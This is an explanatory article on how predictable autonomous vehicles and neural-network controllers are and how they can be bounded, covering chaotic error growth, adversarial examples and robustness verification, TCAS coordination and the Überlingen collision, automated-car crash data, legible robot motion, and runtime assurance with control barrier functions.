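The rate at which errors grow can fluctuate around its average. Boffetta and colleagues measured prediction horizons for the Lorenz system, three equations that began as a simple model of moving air. At a setting where errors grew fairly steadily, the horizon averaged 10.8 time units, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. At a setting where the growth rate fluctuated strongly, the average was 8.2 and the standard deviation about 4.4. With that much variation, many forecasts fail well before the average horizon, so the average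 would be a poor safety limit. An encounter between two aircraft may last only seconds, so the relevant growth rate is the one during the encounter.

The space a system can move in also limits how large its forecast error can grow. A drone confined to a corridor 5 metres wide can never be 10 metres to one side of its forecast position, but the formula still gives a horizon of 9.2 seconds for an error of that size.

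Different parts of one system can also have different prediction horizons. Boffetta and colleagues describe a system of two planets and a small asteroid that moves chaotically. The asteroid barely disturbs the planets, so astronomers can forecast the planets' motion for a very long time. The formula still gives the planets the same short horizon as the asteroid, because the three bodies strictly form a single chaotic system with a single λ. Similarly, forecasters can predict large-scale weather about ten days ahead, even though errors about small air currents grow quickly.

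*Predictability in the large* handles such cases by letting the growth rate depend on the size of the error. The horizon is then a sum over all the sizes that the error passes through, as *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* sets out:

T = ∫ d(ln s) / λ(s), from s = δ to s = Δ.

If the drone's errors grew at 0.5 per second until they reached 1 metre and at 0.1 per second after that, the horizon would be 4.6 + 23.0 = 27.6 seconds instead of 9.2. Large errors usually grow more slowly than small ones, so letting the growth rate change with the size of the error tends to give longer horizons.

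Finally, the mathematics behind λ assumes that the system's equations are smooth. A rule that switches from "turn left" to "turn right" at zero degrees has a jump there, so no finite growth rate describes what happens at that point. Neural networks that choose between categories have the same kind of jump.

### How a tiny change can alter a network's decision

A frozen network that classifies images has a decision boundary, which consists of the images whose top two category scores are equal. Two images on opposite sides of it get different answers, however similar they are. When an image's top two scores are nearly equal, rounding differences or a change in the image can change the answer.

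An image offers many places to make such a change. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which a network typically receives on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that the gap between two scores is a weighted sum of these numbers and that every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each number by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, can then move the gap by

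3,072 × 0.1 × 1/255 ≈ 1.2,

provided that every change goes in the direction that narrows the gap. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the gap by only about 0.02. Real networks are more complicated, but many of them behave like weighted sums within small regions.

A neural network can give steady answers under random sensor noise and still give a wrong one after a carefully chosen change to the image that no person would notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Rain and camera noise aren't chosen to cause errors, so adversarial examples overstate how often ordinary conditions will alter a decision. But when an image already lies very close to the boundary between two classifications, ordinary noise can be enough to change the decision.

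### Limiting sensitivity with a Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a network's scores can change. A function f has a Lipschitz constant K if, for any two inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖,

where the double bars measure size. If K is 2, the output can move at most twice as far as the input.

Suppose each score obeys this bound and the top score leads the runner-up by a margin m. If the input moves by a distance r, the top score can fall by at most Kr and the runner-up can rise by at most Kr, so the decision cannot change while r is less than m/(2K). With a margin of 0.4 and K = 2, any input change smaller than 0.1 leaves the decision unchanged. The bound still allows a decision boundary, but only at a distance of at least 0.1 from this input.

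A Lipschitz constant can also provide a guaranteed prediction horizon. If each step of a vehicle's motion multiplies any error by at most K, an initial error δ grows to at most Kⁿδ after n steps. Errors shrink if K is below 1 (a contraction). If K is above 1, the forecast stays within its tolerance Δ for at least ln(Δ/δ)/ln K steps. K bounds the worst-case growth, while λ describes typical growth.

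Finding a K small enough to be useful is difficult. Engineers can calculate a constant for each layer of a network and multiply them together, but ten layers with a constant of 2 give a total of 1,024. In the example above, the guaranteed safe distance would shrink from 0.1 to about 0.0002. The true constant may be far smaller, because the change that one layer magnifies most may not be the one that the next layer magnifies most. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) criticises Lipschitz bounds for becoming more pessimistic with each layer. It also argues that forcing K to be small limits transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, by preventing the sharp switching that some tasks require.

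### What robustness verification proves

Formal verification can give tighter results by examining one region of inputs at a time. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the problem, there is a network Φ, a region X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs. The verifier tries to show that

Φ(x) ∉ S for every x in X.

For a photograph of a stop sign, X might contain every version in which no colour value differs from the original by more than 2/255, and S would contain every answer except "stop sign". Testing can only sample X, because even with just five possible levels for each of 3,072 colour values, the number of possible images would have more than 2,000 digits.

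Many verification tools work with a range for each input value instead of individual images. They calculate the resulting range of each neuron's output, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is still above the highest possible score for anything else, the tool has proved that the network will classify every image within the input ranges as a stop sign.

These calculated ranges are often wider than the real ones. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but treating the two x's as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. A tool that cannot settle the question this way may split it into smaller cases, and the number of cases can grow very quickly. The problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case as networks get larger. A tool may therefore end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

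A proof covers only the stated region, so it does not apply to a different photograph of the same sign or to glare that changes the colours by more than 2/255. Regulators still want this kind of evidence. According to Brat's summary in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2021 draft guidance on machine learning asked applicants to analyse the robustness or stability of their trained models.

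### How large a network and region tools can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how 13 verification tools performed in the annual competition. Each question consisted of a network, a region, a property to prove and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on five sets of questions.

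| Networks | Parameters | Region | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimators of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | Ranges of sensor readings | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | Variants of one image | 25 | 127 | 28 |
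| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Variants of one image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers trained to be robust, with many hard questions | Not stated | Changes of up to 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 per colour value | 27 | 11 | 22 |

These shares do not measure how often a tool would succeed on a product. Organisers removed easy cases from several question sets or added hard ones, and many of the networks are simplified. In a set on object detection, for instance, a much smaller network replaces most of a well-known detector. The regions can also be tiny. In one set, the question is whether a robot's object recogniser gives the same answer when its camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is probably much less than the vibration on a moving vehicle.

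Training a network to be robust makes it easier to prove that small changes to an image won't alter its answer, but some images still have no proof. Ladner and colleagues report a network that correctly classified 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stayed correct under any change of up to 2/255 for 66.0% of the images. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% had a proof. A wider version of the 2/255 network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but only 60.3% of the images had a proof. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the tool ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wider network and 6.6% for the original.

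Researchers have obtained narrower guarantees for larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of individual attention layers in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. These guarantees limit what can happen inside a layer, but do not prove that the model's answer will stay the same.

The network that most tools analyse also differs from the one that runs on a vehicle, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real processors round. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that analyse the program itself, rounding included, and found that networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the limit of what these tools could handle. For comparison, an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons.

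The tools can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN was among them, with one such failure. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs of their results. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, called neural network verification an open problem, and the 2026 report repeats that judgement.

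### Three reasons a forecast can fail

Engineers often use "unpredictable" for three problems that need different remedies: the system is sensitive to small changes, an observer knows too little about the system's state, or other road or airspace users may do something unexpected.

Sensitivity, which λ measures in the horizon formula, depends on the system's design. Designers can reduce it, for example, by replacing potential fields with a fixed passing rule or by training a network whose scores change less when its inputs change.

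Incomplete knowledge is a limitation of the observer. The initial error δ is part of it, but Boffetta and colleagues point out that forecasters may also have imprecise equations or leave out details they cannot measure. An observer might know a drone's position perfectly and still misjudge its path because of an unknown payload. Better sensors and communication both improve predictions. If the drone with the ±0.01° switching point announced "turning right", a nearby pilot could predict the turn without any change to the drone's steering.

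The formula does not account for other people's decisions. Suppose an observer knows another drone's position and speed exactly, but its operator could accelerate it sideways at up to 2 metres per second squared at any moment. After t seconds, the drone could be up to ½ × 2 × t² metres to either side of its expected path. The possible error reaches 10 metres in about 3.2 seconds, and better measurement cannot extend that time. The observer needs to know what the operator intends, or have a rule that limits what the operator may do.

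These problems can look alike from inside a vehicle. In the five-vehicle simulation, the vehicles all followed the same fixed method, and runs differed only in the starting positions. Yet to a pilot in one vehicle, the others would seem to be making arbitrary choices. An engineer who blamed unpredictable traffic would overlook the guidance method that caused the problem.

In simulation, engineers can separate the causes of unpredictability by changing one thing at a time. For example, they can replay recorded traffic and shift the vehicle's starting position by a few centimetres. A large change in the vehicle's manoeuvre points to sensitivity. If the manoeuvre hardly changes but forecasts improve when the observer receives more data about the vehicle, the observer lacked information. If forecasts work with recorded traffic but fail when the other vehicles can react, the engineers need a better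 model of those reactions. The reactions may also add sensitivity, because a small swerve by one vehicle can make another brake, which then forces the first to swerve again.

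## How unpredictability affects people and other vehicles

Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same height, and each must turn left or right. They pass safely if both turn right or both turn left, but if one turns right and the other left, they move to the same side and stay on a collision course. Neidhoefer and colleagues point out that if each aircraft picks a direction at random, they stay on a collision course in half of these encounters.

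One pilot cannot improve those odds alone. If the first aircraft turns right with probability p and the second with probability q, the chance of passing safely is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If a drone is equally likely to turn left or right, a pilot has a 50% chance of passing it safely, however often the pilot turns right. If the drone turns right 90% of the time, a pilot who always turns right passes it safely in 90% of encounters.

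Section 91.113 of the US federal aviation regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Right-of-way rules*, requires both pilots to turn right when their aircraft approach each other "head-on, or nearly so". This is a convention, and turning left would work equally well if everyone did it. The words "nearly so" are vague, and at wider angles a different paragraph of the section gives the right of way to the aircraft on the other's right. But the pilot who must give way will usually turn right anyway, to pass behind, so two pilots who disagree about which paragraph applies will probably still make compatible turns. The convention works only if they see each other in time.

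### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

Airliners carry equipment to help avoid collisions when pilots and controllers have failed to keep aircraft apart. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radios that report an aircraft's identity and altitude. It first warns the crew about traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. ACAS Xa, part of the newer ACAS X family, has the same function but uses different decision logic.

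The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, explains how two aircraft with collision avoidance systems avoid receiving the same advice. Usually one system detects the threat slightly earlier, chooses a direction and sends the other aircraft a restriction, such as "do not pass above". The second system checks for this message before choosing, and selects the opposite direction. Both aircraft repeat their messages at least once a second while the advisory lasts.

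Occasionally, both systems detect the threat at the same moment and choose the same direction. The aircraft with the lower transponder identification number then keeps its advisory, and the other aircraft's system reverses its own. Like the rule about turning right, this tiebreak is arbitrary, but it works because both systems apply it.

EUROCONTROL calls the term "coordination" slightly misleading, because the systems send each other their intended maneuvers but do not negotiate. Each system independently calculates how steeply its own aircraft should climb or descend. TCAS II and ACAS Xa can therefore work together despite their different logic, since neither has to predict the other aircraft's exact path.

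### The Überlingen collision

Coordinated advice helps only if the crews follow it. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at the same height on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

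The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, and a colleague replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended. TCAS later advised the Boeing to descend faster and the Tupolev to climb faster, but the Tupolev kept descending. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first advisories, killing all 71 people aboard.

Investigators concluded that both crews had followed the procedures they had been trained to use. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, while the Boeing operator's manual put TCAS first. Anyone who had read both manuals could have predicted what each crew would do, but the crews had no time to discover that they were working under different rules.

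The German investigators also blamed the late instruction from the controller, who was working alone, and incomplete and partly contradictory international rules on TCAS. In a letter, ICAO (2022), the United Nations aviation agency, drew attention to its guidance that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory, particularly when both aircraft have TCAS.

EUROCONTROL warns that if a crew ignores a coordinated advisory, the other aircraft can be less protected than if the first had carried no TCAS. Suppose aircraft A receives a "climb" advisory and its system sends aircraft B's system a message not to pass above A. B's system must then select "descend". If A's crew descends instead of climbing, the message has put B in greater danger by making it descend too. If A had carried only a transponder, B's system could have selected either direction.

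### How often pilots follow the advice

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses 12 months of radar data from the busiest European airspace, covering over nine million flight hours, to study how pilots respond in practice. The data contained 1,084 encounters with a resolution advisory (RA), and in 912 of them only one of the two aircraft received one.

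One method allowed pilots five seconds to react and then a moderate acceleration, and checked the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. The table groups the results for 894 advisories.

| Response after eight seconds | "Climb" or "descend" | "Level off" |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 85 (31%) | 407 (65%) |
| Right direction, but too weak | 104 (39%) | 177 (28%) |
| No response | 63 (23%) | 14 (2%) |
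| Opposite direction | 9 (3%) | 0 |
| Excessive | 9 (3%) | 26 (4%) |

Pilots rarely did the opposite of what TCAS advised, but they followed fewer than a third of its advisories to climb or descend in the way its designers expected. They followed "climb" advisories more often when they were already climbing (40%) than when they were descending (25%) or in level flight (2 of 22).

In close encounters with a "descend" advisory, the aircraft passed an average of 393 feet apart vertically when the pilot followed it (five cases), an average of 250 feet when the pilot did not respond (nine cases) and 69 feet in the one case where the pilot did the opposite. This pattern fits the theory, but it is weak evidence for the size of the effect because there were few cases and Michalski and Drozdowski did not estimate how far apart the aircraft would have passed without TCAS. The results for "level off"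 advisories showed no such pattern.

EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots and found that crews had not followed 15% of TCAS advisories. In 45% of those cases, the main reason was that the crew could see the other aircraft. But a crew that can see another aircraft doesn't know what manoeuvre that aircraft's TCAS has just advised, and may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

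Airbus offers an autopilot mode that flies the advisory automatically, which makes the response less dependent on the pilot. In September 2021, it was active on 31% of A320-family aircraft and 33% of A330s in operation. A real risk remains. EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 serious cases in which aircraft came too close while en route, and two of the seven most severe involved a crew that had not followed an advisory.

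### Rear-end crashes and surprise

Cars generally have no equivalent of the TCAS messages. A driver following an automated car has to guess when it will brake, mostly from experience with human drivers. If the car brakes hard for a plastic bag that a person would have driven over, the driver behind may rear-end it.

Crash records are consistent with this worry. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) analyzed 322 crashes involving automated vehicles, of which 191 (59%) were rear-end crashes. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (Palit et al., 2025) cites earlier research on California's crash reports that also found rear-end collisions to be the most common type.

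The 59% includes crashes in which the automated vehicle may have been the following vehicle. In 105 of the 191 crashes, the vehicle in front had already stopped, perhaps at a red light. In another 38, the following vehicle was manoeuvring, such as changing lanes. The vehicle in front was slowing down in only 35, or 11% of all the crashes. Those 35 fit the surprise explanation best, although a car that braked abruptly might also have stopped before the impact.

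Even if the automated vehicle was always in front, a high share of rear-end crashes would not prove that it surprised anyone. Suppose human-driven cars have 30 rear-end crashes and 70 others over some distance. If automated cars had 30 rear-end crashes but only 20 others over the same distance, their rear-end share would be 60% instead of 30%, although other drivers hit them from behind just as often. The driver behind may also have been looking at a phone or following too closely. Reporting also differs, because California requires companies testing automated vehicles to report even minor damage, while many human drivers never report a small bump.

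Investigations of unexpected braking provide more direct evidence. In February 2022, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints of sudden braking in nine months. That is about one complaint per 1,200 cars, but reporting is voluntary, so the real frequency could be much higher. NHTSA knew of no resulting crashes at the time. In 2024 it opened another inquiry after two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox robotaxis that had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles the following year. Two crashes are too few to establish a rate for such collisions.

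A car could have a low crash rate and still often surprise the driver behind. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. The study, led by Waymo's own researchers, reported that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. To measure surprise, researchers would need to compare how hard automated and human-driven cars brake in the same situations, and how closely other drivers are following.

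### Predictable and legible motion

People working near a robot often need to know what it is trying to do. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa defined two properties of motion that can help. Motion is predictable, in their narrower sense, if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the motion.

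When a robot arm reaches for the right-hand of two cups close together, someone who knows which cup is the target expects a straight reach. But for much of the way, a straight reach towards the right-hand cup looks almost the same as one towards the left-hand cup. If the arm first swings out to the right, its target becomes obvious sooner, but the path may seem odd to someone who already knew the target.

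Dragan and colleagues scored legibility by averaging the probability that an observer would assign to the correct goal G during the motion:

L = ∫ P(G | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

The weight f(t) is larger early on, when knowing the goal is most useful. Suppose an observer is 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% confident that the right-hand cup is the goal in the four quarters of a straight reach, and 70%, 90%, 95% and 100% confident in those of a curved one. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the straight reach scores 0.64 and the curved one 0.84.

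In their experiments, people watched videos of reaches and stopped each one when they thought they knew the goal. They generally recognised the goal sooner when the motion was planned to be legible. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan and other colleagues tested people working alongside a robot. Collaboration was more fluent with legible motion than with predictable motion. Motion planned only to reach the goal without a collision could harm coordination. These were laboratory tasks with a few possible goals. On a road, a car that swung left to make a right turn more obvious could mislead other road users.

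Under the international collision regulations, a ship's crew must make any change of course large enough, if circumstances allow, for another vessel's crew to notice easily, and should avoid a series of small changes. A drone could make its course changes legible in the same way by turning right earlier and further than it needs to.

### Satellites that manoeuvre automatically

A pilot in a head-on encounter mainly needs to know which way the other aircraft will turn. Satellite operators often plan days ahead, so they need a forecast of the other satellite's path. A small manoeuvre can quickly make that forecast wrong. If a satellite in a low, nearly circular orbit changes its speed by one centimetre per second, it will be roughly 2.6 kilometres from its forecast position a day later.

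SpaceX's Starlink satellites plan and carry out avoidance manoeuvres automatically. The company shares files that list each satellite's expected positions, including planned manoeuvres, along with a covariance, a set of numbers describing how far the true position may differ from the forecast in each direction. The uncertainty is usually greatest along the direction of travel. Another operator can combine this uncertainty with that of its own satellite's position to calculate the probability of a collision.

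If both operators respond to the same warning, they may move their satellites into each other's new path, like the two aircraft that turn to the same side. To avoid this, NASA and SpaceX agreed in 2021 that Starlink satellites would move out of the way of NASA's spacecraft, which would keep to their planned paths.

Other operators may have no such agreement. In December 2021, China told the United Nations that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites that year. It complained that one of the satellites had been manoeuvring continuously, with an unknown strategy and orbital errors that were hard to assess. The United States replied that the estimated collision risk had been too low to trigger an emergency warning. Both could have been right, because the actual risk may have been low, but China's operators could not have confirmed that without knowing where the satellite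 was going.

### When a supervisor can intervene

Designers often rely on a person to take over if an autonomous system goes wrong. That person has to notice the problem, decide what to do and act before harm occurs. Noticing takes longer when the system's normal behaviour is erratic, because a fault at first looks like ordinary variation.

Suppose an automated car normally wanders up to 0.2 metres from the centre of its lane. A fault makes it drift sideways at 0.5 metres per second, and it leaves the lane once it is 1 metre from the centre. If the drift begins at the centre, the car exceeds its normal range after 0.4 seconds, and the supervisor has 1.6 seconds left to respond. If the car normally wanders up to 0.7 metres, only 0.6 seconds remain. A supervisor who needs one second to correct the steering could keep the first car in its lane but not the second, even though the fault is the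 same.

The supervisor could intervene at the first slight drift, but would then constantly interrupt the second car when nothing was wrong. A display of the car's intended path could reveal a bad plan before the car starts to follow it. If the plan was good but the steering failed to follow it, the display would help only if the supervisor also compared the intended path with the actual one.

Air traffic controllers face a similar problem when an aircraft leaves its assigned height, because the crew may have made a mistake or may be following TCAS. EUROCONTROL therefore wants pilots to report "TCAS RA" as soon as they can. The controller must then stop issuing instructions to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over. Pilots do not add "climb" or "descend", because the advisory may change. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent 13 seconds before the collision,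 while the controller was handling another flight at a different screen.

Taking control may also create risks. Palit and colleagues cite a study of 114 automated-vehicle crashes in which the most common types included rear-end collisions at intersections and crashes around a driver's decision to take over. This does not show that the takeovers caused the crashes, because drivers are most likely to take control when they see trouble coming.

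## Bounding behaviour without predicting the exact path

A person supervising an autonomous vehicle may need a second or more to notice a fault and take control. Software can respond much faster, and it can protect the vehicle without predicting its path. It only has to check, many times a second, that a simple emergency manoeuvre such as braking would still prevent harm. While that remains true, the main controller can steer the vehicle along any path.

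### Stopping a drone before a fence

Suppose a drone must stay inside a virtual fence around the area where it may fly. A neural network plans its route, which nobody can predict. The drone has a top speed of 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. A simple monitoring program can make the drone brake, but braking starts 0.4 seconds after the monitor takes its measurement.

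In the worst case, the drone flies straight at the fence at top speed. It covers 15 × 0.4 = 6 metres before it starts to brake and 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres while braking. The monitor's estimate of its position may also be wrong by 1.5 metres. The monitor must therefore act when the drone appears to be

6 + 22.5 + 1.5 = 30 metres

from the fence. Inside that line, the network can make the drone circle, zigzag or hover, and nobody has to forecast which. The calculation uses facts about the drone's brakes, sensors and delay but none about the network, so it stays valid if engineers retrain the network.

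A slower drone can go closer, but the monitor must allow for the network speeding it up during the delay. At a steady 10 metres per second, the drone would need 15.5 metres. If the network accelerated it at 5 metres per second squared throughout the 0.4-second delay, it would reach 12 metres per second and need 20.3 metres.

### Reachable and invariant sets

A reachable set contains every state that a system could be in at a given time:

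R(t) = { x(t) : x(0) ∈ X₀, with u(s) ∈ U and w(s) ∈ W for 0 ≤ s ≤ t }.

Here x is the state, such as position and speed, and X₀ is the set of possible starting states. The command at time s is u(s), and U contains every command the motors can carry out. The disturbance w(s) could be a gust of wind, and W is the range of disturbances the designer allows for.

If the drone starts at 10 metres per second and can accelerate or brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, it will be between 7.5 and 12.5 metres ahead after one second. After four seconds, it could be anywhere from its starting point to 57.5 metres ahead. A monitor that braked whenever this range reached the fence would keep the drone much further from it than necessary, because most of the range comes from commands that the monitor could still overrule.

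Invariant sets avoid this problem. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish states that break no rule now from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is going to. A safe set leaves out such states. It is forward invariant, which means that a system starting inside it stays inside it:

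if x(0) ∈ C, then x(t) ∈ C for every later t.

Whether a set is invariant depends on the controller. If at least one controller can keep the system inside the set, the set is control invariant. The largest such set within the safety constraints is the viability kernel, and from any state outside it, no controller can prevent an eventual violation of those constraints.

If we ignore delay and position error, the drone's safe set contains every combination of distance d from the fence and speed v for which d is at least v²/(2b), where b is the drone's braking rate. This gives bounded predictability with a set S that does not grow over time, so an observer can be sure that the drone will never cross the fence.

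### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a safe set into a limit on each command. Engineers describe the set with a function h that is positive inside, zero at the edge and negative outside. For the drone, h = d − v²/(2b), which is the distance that would remain if it braked fully now.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Under mild conditions, a system stays in the set if h never falls while it is zero. This requirement restricts the controller only at the edge of the set. Some later methods were stricter than necessary, requiring that h never fall anywhere. Under those methods, the drone could never use up any of its spare distance, even a kilometre from the fence.

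The modern condition lets h fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

sup over u ∈ U of ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x)).

The state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) is the part that happens regardless of the command and g(x)u is the part the command causes. The gradient ∇h(x) lists how strongly h responds to each component of the state, so the product on the left is the rate at which h changes. "Sup" stands for supremum, in effect the highest rate any available command can achieve. The function α is zero at zero and increases with h. There must therefore always be an available command that keeps h from falling faster than α(h). Ames and colleagues show that a controller keeps the system in the safe set if it always picks such a command and its commands do not jump.

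If α(h) is a constant α times h, the drone's acceleration towards the fence can be at most b(αh/v − 1). The table gives this limit for a drone approaching at 10 metres per second, again ignoring delay and position error. Negative numbers mean the drone must brake.

| Distance to fence | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration if α = 1 per second | Highest acceleration if α = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
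| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

A safety filter applies the limit by choosing the permitted command closest to the one that the main controller wants. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) writes this as

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to the barrier condition,

where u_nom is the wanted command. With α = 1, if the network asks the drone to hold its speed 15 metres from the fence, the filter makes it brake at 2.5 instead. If the network asks it to brake at 3, the filter changes nothing. Sideways commands do not affect h, so the network can still turn the drone left or right along the fence.

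A larger α leaves the network in control for longer but requires sharper braking at the end. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar setting to filters that normally act only at the edge of an invariant set.

Finding a suitable h is often the hardest step. Using the distance d alone would fail, because a braking command changes the drone's speed first and its distance only later, so the command does not appear in the condition. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) builds safety filters by solving Poisson's equation.

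Ames and colleagues also show that a system can return to the safe set after noise pushes it out, provided the condition holds outside the set as well as inside. It does not hold outside the set for the drone, because once the drone is going too fast to stop in time, it is already braking as hard as it can.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

Runtime assurance uses a trusted monitor to keep a less trusted controller within bounds. In the Simplex design, the monitor switches to a separate backup controller instead of adjusting the command. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version that would work as follows on the drone:

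1. The neural network proposes a command for the next tenth of a second.
2. The monitor calculates where the command would take the drone.
3. The monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre, full braking, from that new position.
4. If the drone would stop before the fence, the switch passes on the network's command. Otherwise the backup controller brakes.
5. When a stated release condition is met, the switch returns control to the network.

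This works because the monitor always checks one step ahead. If it rejects a command, it confirmed a tenth of a second earlier that braking from the drone's present position would succeed. A drone that starts in a safe position can therefore always stop, whatever the network outputs, provided that the monitor's model of the drone is right.

The simulated manoeuvre must end in a state that the vehicle can safely maintain. A multirotor drone can hover, an aeroplane can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that stays clear of its neighbours. Hobbs and colleagues call these states the backup set. Engineers can sometimes calculate the whole safe set beforehand, so that the monitor only has to check whether a state belongs to it, but this becomes impractical for complicated systems. Simulation works better for those, although its errors tend to grow as the manoeuvre gets longer.

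The backup controller can even be a neural network, because the monitor checks each escape route it finds. If the controller fails to find a new route, the drone follows the last one the monitor approved.

Designers also have to decide when to return control. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the drone is back in the safe set. A latched system waits for a separate condition, such as a completed manoeuvre or a person's approval.

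### ASTM F3269-21

The standards organisation ASTM International published *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21) in 2021. It sets out a runtime assurance design intended mainly for drones. The standard lists nondeterministic algorithms and machine learning among the reasons for using this design. The untrusted part is called the "complex function", and every other part must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires.

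| Part | Job | In the fence example |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the aircraft in normal operation | The neural network |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the trusted parts use it | Rejects a position that implies an impossible jump |
| Safety monitor | Detects behaviour that would make the aircraft unsafe and selects who controls it | Compares the drone's distance with the 30-metre line |
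| Recovery function | Supplies a trusted command | Brakes and hovers |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Replaces the network's command |

The ASTM standard separates the bound that the aircraft must never cross, here the fence, from the threshold at which the monitor acts, here the 30-metre line. A flight then has four possible outcomes. The drone may never reach the threshold. It may cross the threshold, recover and return to the network's control. It may remain safely under the recovery function, for example because the network keeps steering towards the fence. Or it may cross the fence, in which case the runtime assurance system has failed.

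Designers must also work out where the protection applies. If D_M is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect trouble, and D_RF is the set in which at least one recovery function works, the protected set is

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF.

Suppose the monitor works in any wind, but engineers have shown that braking works only in winds up to 10 metres per second. The system then protects the drone only up to that wind speed, and the standard forbids using it in stronger winds.

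The designer must measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The standard recommends stating an acceptable rate of false alarms, but leaves the number to the designer. It also warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller.

### Behaviour-bounded assurance

Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues, in *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, propose a broader method called bounded behaviour assurance. Engineers specify limits on both what the system does and when it does it. In flight, the software carries out the mission until the system approaches a limit, then gives priority to staying within it. The method uses monitoring and correction to limit nondeterminism rather than remove it.

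Software can also keep timing within bounds. Suppose a drone has 100 milliseconds to process an image and plan a path. Image processing should take 40 milliseconds, and the best planner takes 50. If processing takes 60 milliseconds instead, the best planner would finish at 110, so the software uses a simpler planner that takes 20. The path may be less efficient, but it is ready by the deadline.

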